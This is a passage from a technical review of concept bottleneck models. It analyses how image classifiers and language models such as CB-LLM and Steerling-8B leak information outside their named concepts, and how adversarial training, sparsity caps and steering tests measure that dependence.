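| | Places365 | 35.4 | n/a | 47.3 |

Kulkarni and colleagues evaluated interpretability and steering instead of classification, so their results do not show how much classification accuracy the combination preserves.

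On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the incremental method slightly outperformed the hybrid after discovering only 10 and 15 concepts. On the birds, it did worse than both the hybrid and an ordinary bottleneck that used expert attributes (65.1%). Shang and colleagues suggest that common words cannot describe the small differences between species and that such tasks need specialized candidate lists.

Distillation helped CBM-Suite less than better image features did. Without distillation, accuracy was 82.3% on ImageNet100 and 33.6% on Places365. Adding it closed about 35% of the gap to the teacher on ImageNet100 and about 13% on Places365. With the strongest image encoder that Tapli and colleagues tested, CBM-Suite reached 96.1% on ImageNet100, compared with 96.6% for the opaque classifier.

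The DBpedia result raises doubt about what these accuracies mean. CT-CBM matched the opaque model with 16 concepts, but its concept detection score was only 52.9%. Predictions this poor seem unlikely to support nearly perfect classification unless the concept activations carry other information.

### Why random concepts can classify well

When Tapli and colleagues replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, a model with linear layers still reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) explain mathematically how this can happen.

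Suppose two image features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, feed two concept neurons with arbitrary weights:

$$c_1 = 2z_1 + z_2 \qquad\qquad c_2 = z_1 - z_2$$

If the right class depends on $z_1$, the final layer can recover $z_1$ as $(c_1 + c_2)/3$, whatever the two concepts are named. With $d$ image features and $k$ random concept neurons, the final layer can exactly reproduce any linear classifier when $k \ge d$.

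Fewer neurons can still give a good approximation. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the average squared error is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2 \qquad \text{for } k < d$$

where $w$ holds the weights of the classifier to reproduce and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the image features in any direction. The factor $1 - k/d$ appears because $k$ random directions capture, on average, a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. This limit falls steadily to zero as $k$ approaches $d$.

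Even with enough concepts, training may not find this solution. In a comparison by Shang and colleagues, one earlier model had 1,175 concepts for CLIP vectors with 1,024 entries but reached 54.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while a linear classifier on the same vectors reached 70.0%. Shang and colleagues recommend using fewer concepts than the vector has entries, as their own models do.

The non-linear step in CBM-Suite makes the choice of concepts matter more. With random strings as concepts, its accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by about 25 points to near 60%, though guessing among the 100 classes would give only 1%. Meaningless concepts can therefore still carry a lot of information about the class, even though the step prevents the model from collapsing into a linear classifier.

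### Limiting the number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose a cap on how many concepts the final layer can use for each class. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of nonzero concept weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big[(W_F)_{ij} \ne 0\big]$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $k$ is the number of concepts. The model can keep a long list of concepts, but at an NEC of 5 it uses only five per class on average, few enough for a person to check. To reach the target NEC, the researchers adjust a penalty on the weights and then remove the smallest weights.

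Their own model, VLG-CBM, also tries to make its concept labels more accurate. A language model suggests visual features for each class, and an object detector looks for them in every training image. The concept neurons then learn from the detector's results. These are the accuracies in percent at an NEC of 5, for VLG-CBM and for concept neurons with random weights:

| Image features | Task | Random concepts | VLG-CBM |
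|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 67.6 | 88.6 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| CLIP | Bird species | 25.4 | 60.4 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 18.0 | 59.7 |
| Standard image network | Bird species | 68.9 | 75.8 |
| Standard image network | ImageNet | 41.5 | 73.2 |

With CLIP features, the cap clearly separates trained concepts from random ones. But for birds with a standard image network, random concepts reached 68.9%, above the 53.5% of an established method that takes its concepts from a language model. The image network may already have separated the species well, and the final layer could choose the most useful of 512 random directions for each species, so five directions were enough for fairly good predictions.

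The cap does make short explanations more faithful. Many systems display only the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction, although the final layer uses many more. Srivastava and colleagues tested this practice by removing all but the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, but it changed between 49% and 98% of the predictions of three models without a cap.

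A low NEC limits how many activations can carry hidden information, but not how much each one can carry. In a hybrid model, a cap on NEC would also have to count the unsupervised neurons. Otherwise it would push the final layer to rely on them, just as a penalty on only the concept weights would.

### Hidden information in accurate concept neurons

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured hidden information directly. Training on concept labels encourages each neuron to encode its concept but does not prevent it from encoding other information too.

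Almudévar and colleagues ran one of their tests on MPI3D, a collection of images of a robot arm holding an object. The task was to identify the object's shape. The concepts included the object's color and size but left out the arm's horizontal position. They then trained one network to predict this position from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the values of the concept neurons. Adding the neurons' values removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about the position, so the neurons carried information that the concepts did not.

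To remove such information, the researchers added a penalty that pulls every activation toward a fixed target for its label, such as 3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 when it is absent. For an activation with average value $f_j(x)$ and target $t(c_j)$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\big(f_j(x) - t(c_j)\big)^2$$

If two x-rays both show bone spurs, activations of 2 and 4 would both indicate the concept correctly, but the difference between them could encode other information. The penalty pulls both toward 3. The resulting design is called a minimal concept bottleneck model.

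The strongest penalty removed all the measured information about the arm's position. Concept accuracy stayed at 100%, but task accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, so about 75 points of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy had depended on information outside its concepts.

The losses were smaller on ordinary photographs:

| Data | Ordinary bottleneck | Medium penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
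| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species | 77.6% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 88.7% |

Despite these figures, ordinary models may still have contained considerable hidden information. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty reduced the measured amount only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues note that removing all of it is difficult when images vary widely.

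The penalty also helped with interventions. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the ordinary model's errors, because each correction erased useful hidden information along with the mistake. Models with a weak or medium penalty generally responded best when users corrected only some of the concepts.

Information hidden in a neuron does not always reach the output. On MPI3D, one model rounded its concepts before the final layer, yet its neurons' values could still be used to remove 28.2% of the uncertainty about the arm's position. Its task accuracy was only 24.2%, because the final layer received the rounded values.

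### The side channel as a remedy for leakage

Removing hidden information lowers accuracy because the concept set is still incomplete. Havasi and colleagues therefore argue that unsupervised neurons are a better place for the missing information. In their example of leakage, a model has only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which apply to both cats and dogs. It still separates the two animals by giving "fur" a slightly higher probability for cats and "tail" a slightly higher probability for dogs.

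One remedy rounds each predicted concept to 0 or 1 and adds a side channel for information the concepts miss. Predicting the concepts one after another also lets the model learn how they relate, for instance that "fur" and "scales" do not occur together.

They first tested rounding and ordered prediction without a side channel, on data with complete concepts. On the bird data, the model predicted all 112 concepts correctly for 81.4% of the photographs and identified the species in 81.7%. The most accurate leaky model identified the species in 82.7% of the photographs but predicted all the concepts correctly for only 47.9%. On the hospital records, the rounded model was slightly better than every leaky model on both measures.

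Havasi and colleagues then removed groups of concepts. Without a side channel, the rounded model was less accurate than a leaky model trained on the same concepts. Adding a side channel of 100 unsupervised neurons for the bird data and 20 for the hospital records closed the gap. They conclude that the side channel captures the same information that otherwise leaks into the concepts. Equal accuracy makes this plausible but does not prove it, since two models can reach the same accuracy with different information.

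Corrections generally still worked in these models, although that alone does not rule out reliance on the side channel. The side channel also increased the time for one pass through the training data from 173 to 309 seconds on the hospital records, but made almost no difference to it on the birds.

Users can also include a side channel when accuracy matters most and leave it out when the concepts must explain the whole prediction, a choice that a leaky bottleneck doesn't give them. Almudévar and colleagues likewise suggest adding a separate variable to their minimal models to hold missing information, so that the concept neurons can stay free of it.

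Designers can also name concepts and keep a side channel. Havasi and colleagues propose inspecting the unsupervised neurons after training. If any match an understandable concept, they would add those to the named set.

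## Concept bottlenecks in generative language models

A generative language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and no realistic list of named concepts could cover everything needed to predict the next one. Builders of concept bottleneck language models therefore routinely add unsupervised neurons, and must then check whether the named concepts still affect the text.

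### Why next-word prediction needs unsupervised neurons

A language model could have four concept neurons, one for each of four news topics, and a linear final layer that receives only their activations. In an article about sports, the "sports" activation would be 1 and the others 0 at every position, so the final layer would assign the same next-word probabilities throughout. It might favor "team" and "season", but it could not form a sentence, because it would have no information about the preceding words.

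A topic label supplies little of the information needed to predict a text. As a rough estimate, suppose each word is as hard to guess as a choice among 16 equally likely words. Each word then contains 4 bits of information, and 100 words contain 400 bits. A label with four equally likely topics supplies 2 bits, or 0.5% of the total. In CIFAR-100, by comparison, the superclass supplied about 65% of the information needed to identify the class.

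Sun and colleagues built concept bottleneck models for both text classification and text generation. Their classifiers had between 208 and 476 concepts and no unsupervised neurons, yet their accuracy was within 0.6 points of an ordinary fine-tuned classifier, or above it, on all four datasets. This was partly because the researchers corrected the concept labels during training, using the correct class to set the scores of all concepts belonging to other classes to zero. Without that correction, the classifiers were up to 5 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Even so, a few hundred concepts were nearly enough for classification, while Sun and colleagues considered unsupervised neurons necessary for text generation.

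### How CB-LLM generates text

The text-generating model CB-LLM starts from Llama3-8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters. At each position, Llama3 computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. Two layers process this hidden state in parallel. One contains the concept neurons, whose negative values are set to zero, and the other contains the unsupervised neurons. A linear final layer combines both sets of values into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

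The concepts are the class labels of four datasets. SST2 and Yelp Polarity contain positive and negative reviews, AG News has four topics, and DBpedia has 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry, such as companies and plants. None of these models therefore has more than 14 concept neurons.

The neurons' activations change as the text continues. In one review, the sentiment neurons were neutral at "zero" and became strongly positive at "zero complaints".

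Training minimizes the sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalizes | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Wrong concept predictions | The concept neurons |
| Token loss | Wrong next-token predictions | The whole text-generating model |
| Detection loss | Wrong concept predictions by an auxiliary classifier | The auxiliary classifier |
| Negative entropy loss | Confident predictions by the auxiliary classifier | The unsupervised neurons |
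| Weight penalty | Large weights from concept neurons to tokens | The concept weights in the final layer |

The one-sided weight penalty favors the unsupervised neurons, and the detection and entropy losses have to counteract this.

### Adversarial training

These two losses set the auxiliary classifier and the unsupervised neurons against each other:

1. The classifier, a single linear layer, receives the unsupervised values $u$ and learns to predict the concept from them.
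2. The unsupervised neurons change so that the classifier gives every concept the same probability.
3. The classifier adjusts to find any concept information that remains, and both continue to train together.

Suppose that for a sports article the classifier gives "sports" a probability of 97% and the other three topics 1% each. The negative entropy loss, $\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, is then −0.17. It is lowest, at −1.39, when all four probabilities are 25%, so training pushes the unsupervised neurons toward values that lead the classifier to give each topic the same probability. The researchers discard the classifier after training.

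Aiming for chance-level predictions works better than aiming for wrong ones. With two concepts, anyone could recover the right answer from a classifier that was always wrong by reversing its predictions.

The goal is the same as that of the covariance and mutual-information penalties for image models.

### Results with and without the adversary

To measure steerability, Sun and colleagues set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, then had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt. Steerability is the share of generated texts that a separate classifier assigned to the intended class.

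| Data | Concepts | Chance | Steerability without adversary | Steerability with adversary | Concept accuracy without adversary | Concept accuracy with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.9676 | 0.9638 |
| Yelp Polarity | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.9830 | 0.9855 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.9418 | 0.9439 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.9934 | 0.9924 |

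Adversarial training improved steerability on every dataset, while concept accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points and in no consistent direction. On DBpedia, the model trained without the adversary had slightly higher concept accuracy, but setting its concepts produced the intended kind of text only 21% of the time. Concept accuracy therefore cannot show whether a language model's output depends on its concepts.

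Sun and colleagues describe steerability without the adversary as close to that of random generation. That is accurate for SST2 but not for the other datasets. The model without the adversary scored twice the chance level on AG News and about three times the chance level on DBpedia. The chance column is one divided by the number of classes, because a model that ignores the concept setting will get that score whatever it writes, if each class is the target equally often.

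Correcting for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, makes the datasets easier to compare because it shows how much of the possible improvement over chance a model achieves. Adversarial training raised this share from 14% to 64% on SST2, from 38% to 90% on Yelp, from 36% to 80% on AG News and from 15% to 74% on DBpedia. The gain is large on all four datasets, but there was some control even without adversarial training.

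Sun and colleagues also built CB-LLM on Llama2-13B, where steerability ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, and on Mistral-7B, where it ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. They did not train either version without the adversary, so the evidence for its effect comes from Llama3-8B alone.

### What the concept layer costs in fluency

Sun and colleagues checked the quality of the generated text by measuring its perplexity with the original Llama3-8B. A perplexity of 13 means that, on average, each token was about as hard for Llama3 to predict as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens.

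| Data | CB-LLM without adversary | CB-LLM with adversary | Ordinary fine-tuned Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 59.19 | 116.22 | 84.70 |
| Yelp Polarity | 12.39 | 13.03 | 6.62 |
| AG News | 17.93 | 18.25 | 12.52 |
| DBpedia | 35.13 | 37.59 | 41.50 |

The CB-LLM paper describes the differences in perplexity between CB-LLM and the ordinary model as unimportant, because the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can quickly rise to around 500. This supports the claim that CB-LLM writes grammatical sentences, but not that its text is as good as the ordinary model's. On Yelp, perplexity nearly doubled from 6.62 to 13.03, or about one extra bit of surprise per token.

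The adversary accounts for very little of the Yelp difference, since perplexity was already 12.39 without it. On SST2, however, the adversary nearly doubled perplexity. The CB-LLM version of Llama2-13B had higher perplexity than the ordinary model on all four datasets, and on SST2 it was 2.5 times as high.

Perplexity is also a poor way to rank fluent texts. Because it measures how predictable a text is, a repetitive review scores better than an unusual but well-written one. Having human readers or a language model compare the texts directly would give a clearer answer.

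### Setting a concept to 100

An activation of 100 is far outside normal use. On AG News, if the other three activations are 0, an activation of 5.7 for "sports" gives that concept a probability of 99% under the concept loss. Larger activations would barely lower this loss, so training does little to push them much higher.

The size of an activation matters because the final layer multiplies it by a weight. Suppose the weight from "sports" to "coach" is 0.02. An activation of 5.7 adds 0.11 to the score for "coach" and multiplies its odds by 1.12. An activation of 100 adds 2 and multiplies the odds by 7.4. A concept can therefore control the text in the test but hardly affect it in ordinary use. Repeating the test with activations from real texts would measure this difference.

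The test is also easier because there is no prompt, so the unsupervised neurons start with no competing topic. Unlike in an image classifier, where their values stay fixed when someone corrects a concept, a language model recomputes them after each new token from the text so far. If setting "sports" makes the first few words about sports, the unsupervised neurons can then encode that topic and help keep the text on it. A harder test would begin with several sentences about a company's profits and then set "sports".

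Sun and colleagues built a chatbot with two neurons that detect whether a question is harmless or harmful and two that make its answer harmless or toxic. Detection accuracy was 99.96% and steerability was 0.91. This result shows that the neurons control the answers. They do not report a version without adversarial training, so the result does not show how much that training contributed.

Even if steering worked perfectly, the concept neurons would explain only a small part of the text. The "sports" neuron may account for the choice of "coach" over "shareholder", but not for a name, a date or the word order. In bottleneck mode, CB-LLM would have almost no information for forming sentences, and its predictions would rarely match those of normal mode. A low Sidechannel Independence Score would therefore be unavoidable and would not show that the model misuses its unsupervised neurons. A more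 relevant test is whether the concepts determine the parts of the text that they describe.

### Concept information that survives the adversary

CB-LLM's adversary is linear, which limits what it can detect. Suppose there are $K$ equally common concepts and the classifier's weights all start at zero, so that it gives each concept a probability of $1/K$. The gradient of its loss for the weights $v_j$ of concept $j$ is

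$$\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial v_j} = \frac{1}{K}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{concept } j]\Big)$$

This is zero for every concept when the average of $u$ is the same for all concepts. Because the loss is convex, no other weights would then achieve a lower loss, and the classifier does no better than guessing. So a perfectly successful run makes the averages equal, but $u$ can still differ between concepts in other ways.

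The code from an earlier example that distinguished beavers and dolphins from chairs and tables would pass, because its values average zero in both groups. A language model could use the same code for "goal" and "coach" in sports news and "shares" and "profit" in business news. The final layer could then use $u$ alone to choose a word on the right topic.

Adversarial training can also leave behind information that the adversary fails to detect. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to remove information about writers' demographic characteristics from the internal values of text classifiers. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to chance. A new classifier trained on the finished model's values then recovered the characteristics with substantially higher accuracy on the same data. This happened across several tasks, characteristics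 and datasets.

One likely reason is that the adversary trains against a network that keeps changing, while a classifier trained afterward can train for as long as it needs on fixed values. An adversary that performs at chance may therefore just not have kept up with the network. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

Sun and colleagues did not report training a new classifier on CB-LLM's unsupervised values. Their steerability results do not depend on the adversary's accuracy, so they remain good evidence that training removed enough information to matter in practice, though not that it removed all of it. On DBpedia, 24% of the texts still belonged to the wrong class when the intended concept was set to 100, and leftover topic information in $u$ is one possible cause.

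### From a dozen concepts to 33,000

A much longer list of concepts could explain more of the text. Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, has about 33,000 named concepts. It fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly one token after another.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' technical report on Steerling-8B, traces the model's design to the concept bottleneck generative models that Aya Ismail, one of the company's founders, and her colleagues introduced in 2024. Those models combined named concepts with an unsupervised part, and a loss pushed the vectors of the two parts toward orthogonality. Ismail and her colleagues extended the approach to protein language models in 2025.

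Orthogonal vectors can still carry overlapping information. If two orthogonal vectors both appear in every sports article, they both indicate the same topic.

Steerling-8B gives each concept its own vector. When a concept is active, its vector becomes part of the hidden state from which the final layer computes the token scores. Besides the named concepts, the model has about 100,000 "discovered concepts". These have vectors too but no labels, so they are unsupervised neurons in the sense used here. The hidden state $h$ splits into three parts:

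$$h = h_{\text{named}} + h_{\text{disc}} + \varepsilon$$

The first part is the sum of the active named vectors, and the second is the sum of the active discovered vectors. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains after subtracting both from $h$, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. The final layer could therefore produce the same output from $h$ without any concepts. An ordinary bottleneck forces information through the named concepts, but here the amount that passes through them depends on training.

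The sum also means that editing one part works only if the others stay fixed. If a user removed a named concept and the model then recomputed the residual $\varepsilon$ by subtraction, $\varepsilon$ would restore exactly what the user had removed.

### How Steerling-8B learns its concepts

An automatic system labeled the training text in passages of up to a few hundred tokens. It recorded which concepts occurred somewhere in a passage, but not at which words. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability of a concept at token $t$, the model's probability for the whole passage is

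$$1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$$

For three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this gives 0.93. A single high-probability token is enough to make the result high, so the model can learn to connect a concept with particular words.

Another loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce the part of the hidden state that the correct named concepts leave unexplained. A third loss penalizes covariance between the named and discovered parts. Guide Labs argue that a linear measure is appropriate because every score is a sum of these parts. The penalty helps keep one part from linearly repeating another, but it would miss the code for sports and business words, as CB-LLM's linear adversary does.

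During most of training, the model sometimes received the correct named concepts instead of its own predictions. Guide Labs compared models of about 1 billion parameters that kept receiving the correct concepts half the time with models for which these were phased out completely. Phasing them out did not change performance on language tasks, but it made the concepts' names less accurate. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the words the concept promoted, and the average was about 3.7 when training kept the correct concepts and 2.6 when it phased them out.

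### What "84% through concepts" means

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each token comes from its concepts. The technical report computes this share for a token $y$ with final-layer weights $W_y$ as

$$\frac{|h_{\text{named}} \cdot W_y| + |h_{\text{disc}} \cdot W_y|}{|h_{\text{named}} \cdot W_y| + |h_{\text{disc}} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

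and averages it over predictions on held-out text. The numerator includes the discovered concepts, so the figure does not show how much passes through the named ones. Three made-up predictions have the same share:

| Named part | Discovered part | Residual | Total score | Reported share | Named share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 10 | 85% | 5% |
| 5 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 85% | 50% |

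In the second row, the named concepts hardly matter. In the third, contributions partly cancel, so the residual supplies half the final score although its measured share is only 15%. CT-CBM's stopping rule has the same problem.

As in an image classifier, a part that adds the same amount to every score also gains a larger share without changing the prediction.

Some of the discovered concepts are understandable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for the word "you" in six languages and one for typographical errors. People can name such concepts after training, but that does not make all 100,000 understandable.

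The share rose with scale in Guide Labs' experiments, but the finished Steerling-8B reached 88%, below the 92% predicted from smaller models. The measure combines named and discovered concepts, so this trend cannot show whether larger models rely more on the named ones.

### Removing the residual

Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several language tasks. This resembles bottleneck mode but leaves all the discovered concepts in place. A full test would replace both the residual and the discovered part with constants. As with CB-LLM, accuracy would surely fall, but the size of the drop would show how much of the text 33,000 named concepts can explain.

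Training without a residual from the start had a much larger effect. The HellaSwag benchmark requires a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and guessing gives 25% accuracy. In the tests with smaller models, accuracy leveled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual, although it calls it a "small correction term" in its software documentation.

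Both results can be right. Training randomly switched off the residual, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so the model was partly trained without it. The residual may still have helped the rest of the network learn.

The finding is harder to reconcile with results from an earlier version of the design. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a model with no residual, in which every prediction had to pass through named or discovered concepts. The paper reports learning curves that nearly overlapped with those of ordinary models. One difference is that the later design compresses the vectors of the discovered concepts to save memory. In Guide Labs' tests, this lowered the concepts' share from about 90% to 80%, leaving more to the residual. It is unclear whether that explains the different results.

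Guide Labs released the model's weights but not its training code. Outsiders can therefore calculate the named concepts' share, but can't easily repeat the experiments on how training changes that share.

### Overlap that appeared only in the long run

In the full training run, the measured dependence between the named and discovered parts stayed low until the final third, then rose sharply, a problem that small experiments did not predict. Guide Labs attribute the rise to two training schedules. By then, one masked most of the input tokens, and the other gave the model the correct concepts less often.

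An additional training stage lowered the measure by 19%, from 1.91 to 1.55. In that stage, the company returned to a milder masking schedule and penalized covariance between the residual and the named concepts. The earlier penalty had applied only to the discovered concepts, not to the residual.

A setting that keeps overlap low in a small image experiment may therefore not keep it low in a model trained on more than a trillion tokens.

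### Steering Steerling-8B

Guide Labs tested steering by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers. A language model rated each resulting text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept, and again from 0 to 2 on its quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either one is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
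|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before the extra training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before the extra training, concept vector added | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After the extra training, concept vector added | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before the extra training stage, steering produced more of the concept than a prompt did, but it lowered quality considerably. About a third of the 72 tested concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs added their vectors. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having received such added vectors during training. The model's concepts already accounted for 85% of the measured contribution at that point, so a high share does not guarantee that people can control the model through a particular concept.

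Guide Labs therefore included training for steering in the extra stage. It added a concept's vector and trained with two losses, one to make the concept neuron respond and one to increase the probability of words typical of that concept. In a smaller comparison, this raised the average concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24, but quality from 0.99 to 1.14.

When a model has been trained to write about a topic whenever someone adds a vector, good steerability is weaker evidence that it uses the same concept in ordinary predictions. CB-LLM's steering results are more informative about ordinary predictions because its training never included the steering test.

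Suppressing a concept has a similar limitation. Guide Labs apply a negative vector and also directly lower the scores of all words associated with the concept. The second step lowers the score of any word whose final-layer weights align with the concept's vector, even if the named concept contributed nothing to the original prediction. Reducing text about the topic is useful, but it doesn't show that the concept caused the text.

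Prompts that try to undo the steering would be a harder test. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which trains language models for steering during pretraining, tested steered models by adding text meant to remove the chosen concept. Two models steered by a prompt kept 26% and 19% of their original concept scores, while two of the paper's own variants kept 92% and 88%. In a hybrid, a prompt also reaches the output through the unsupervised neurons, so the same attack would show whether those neurons can override a concept the user has set.
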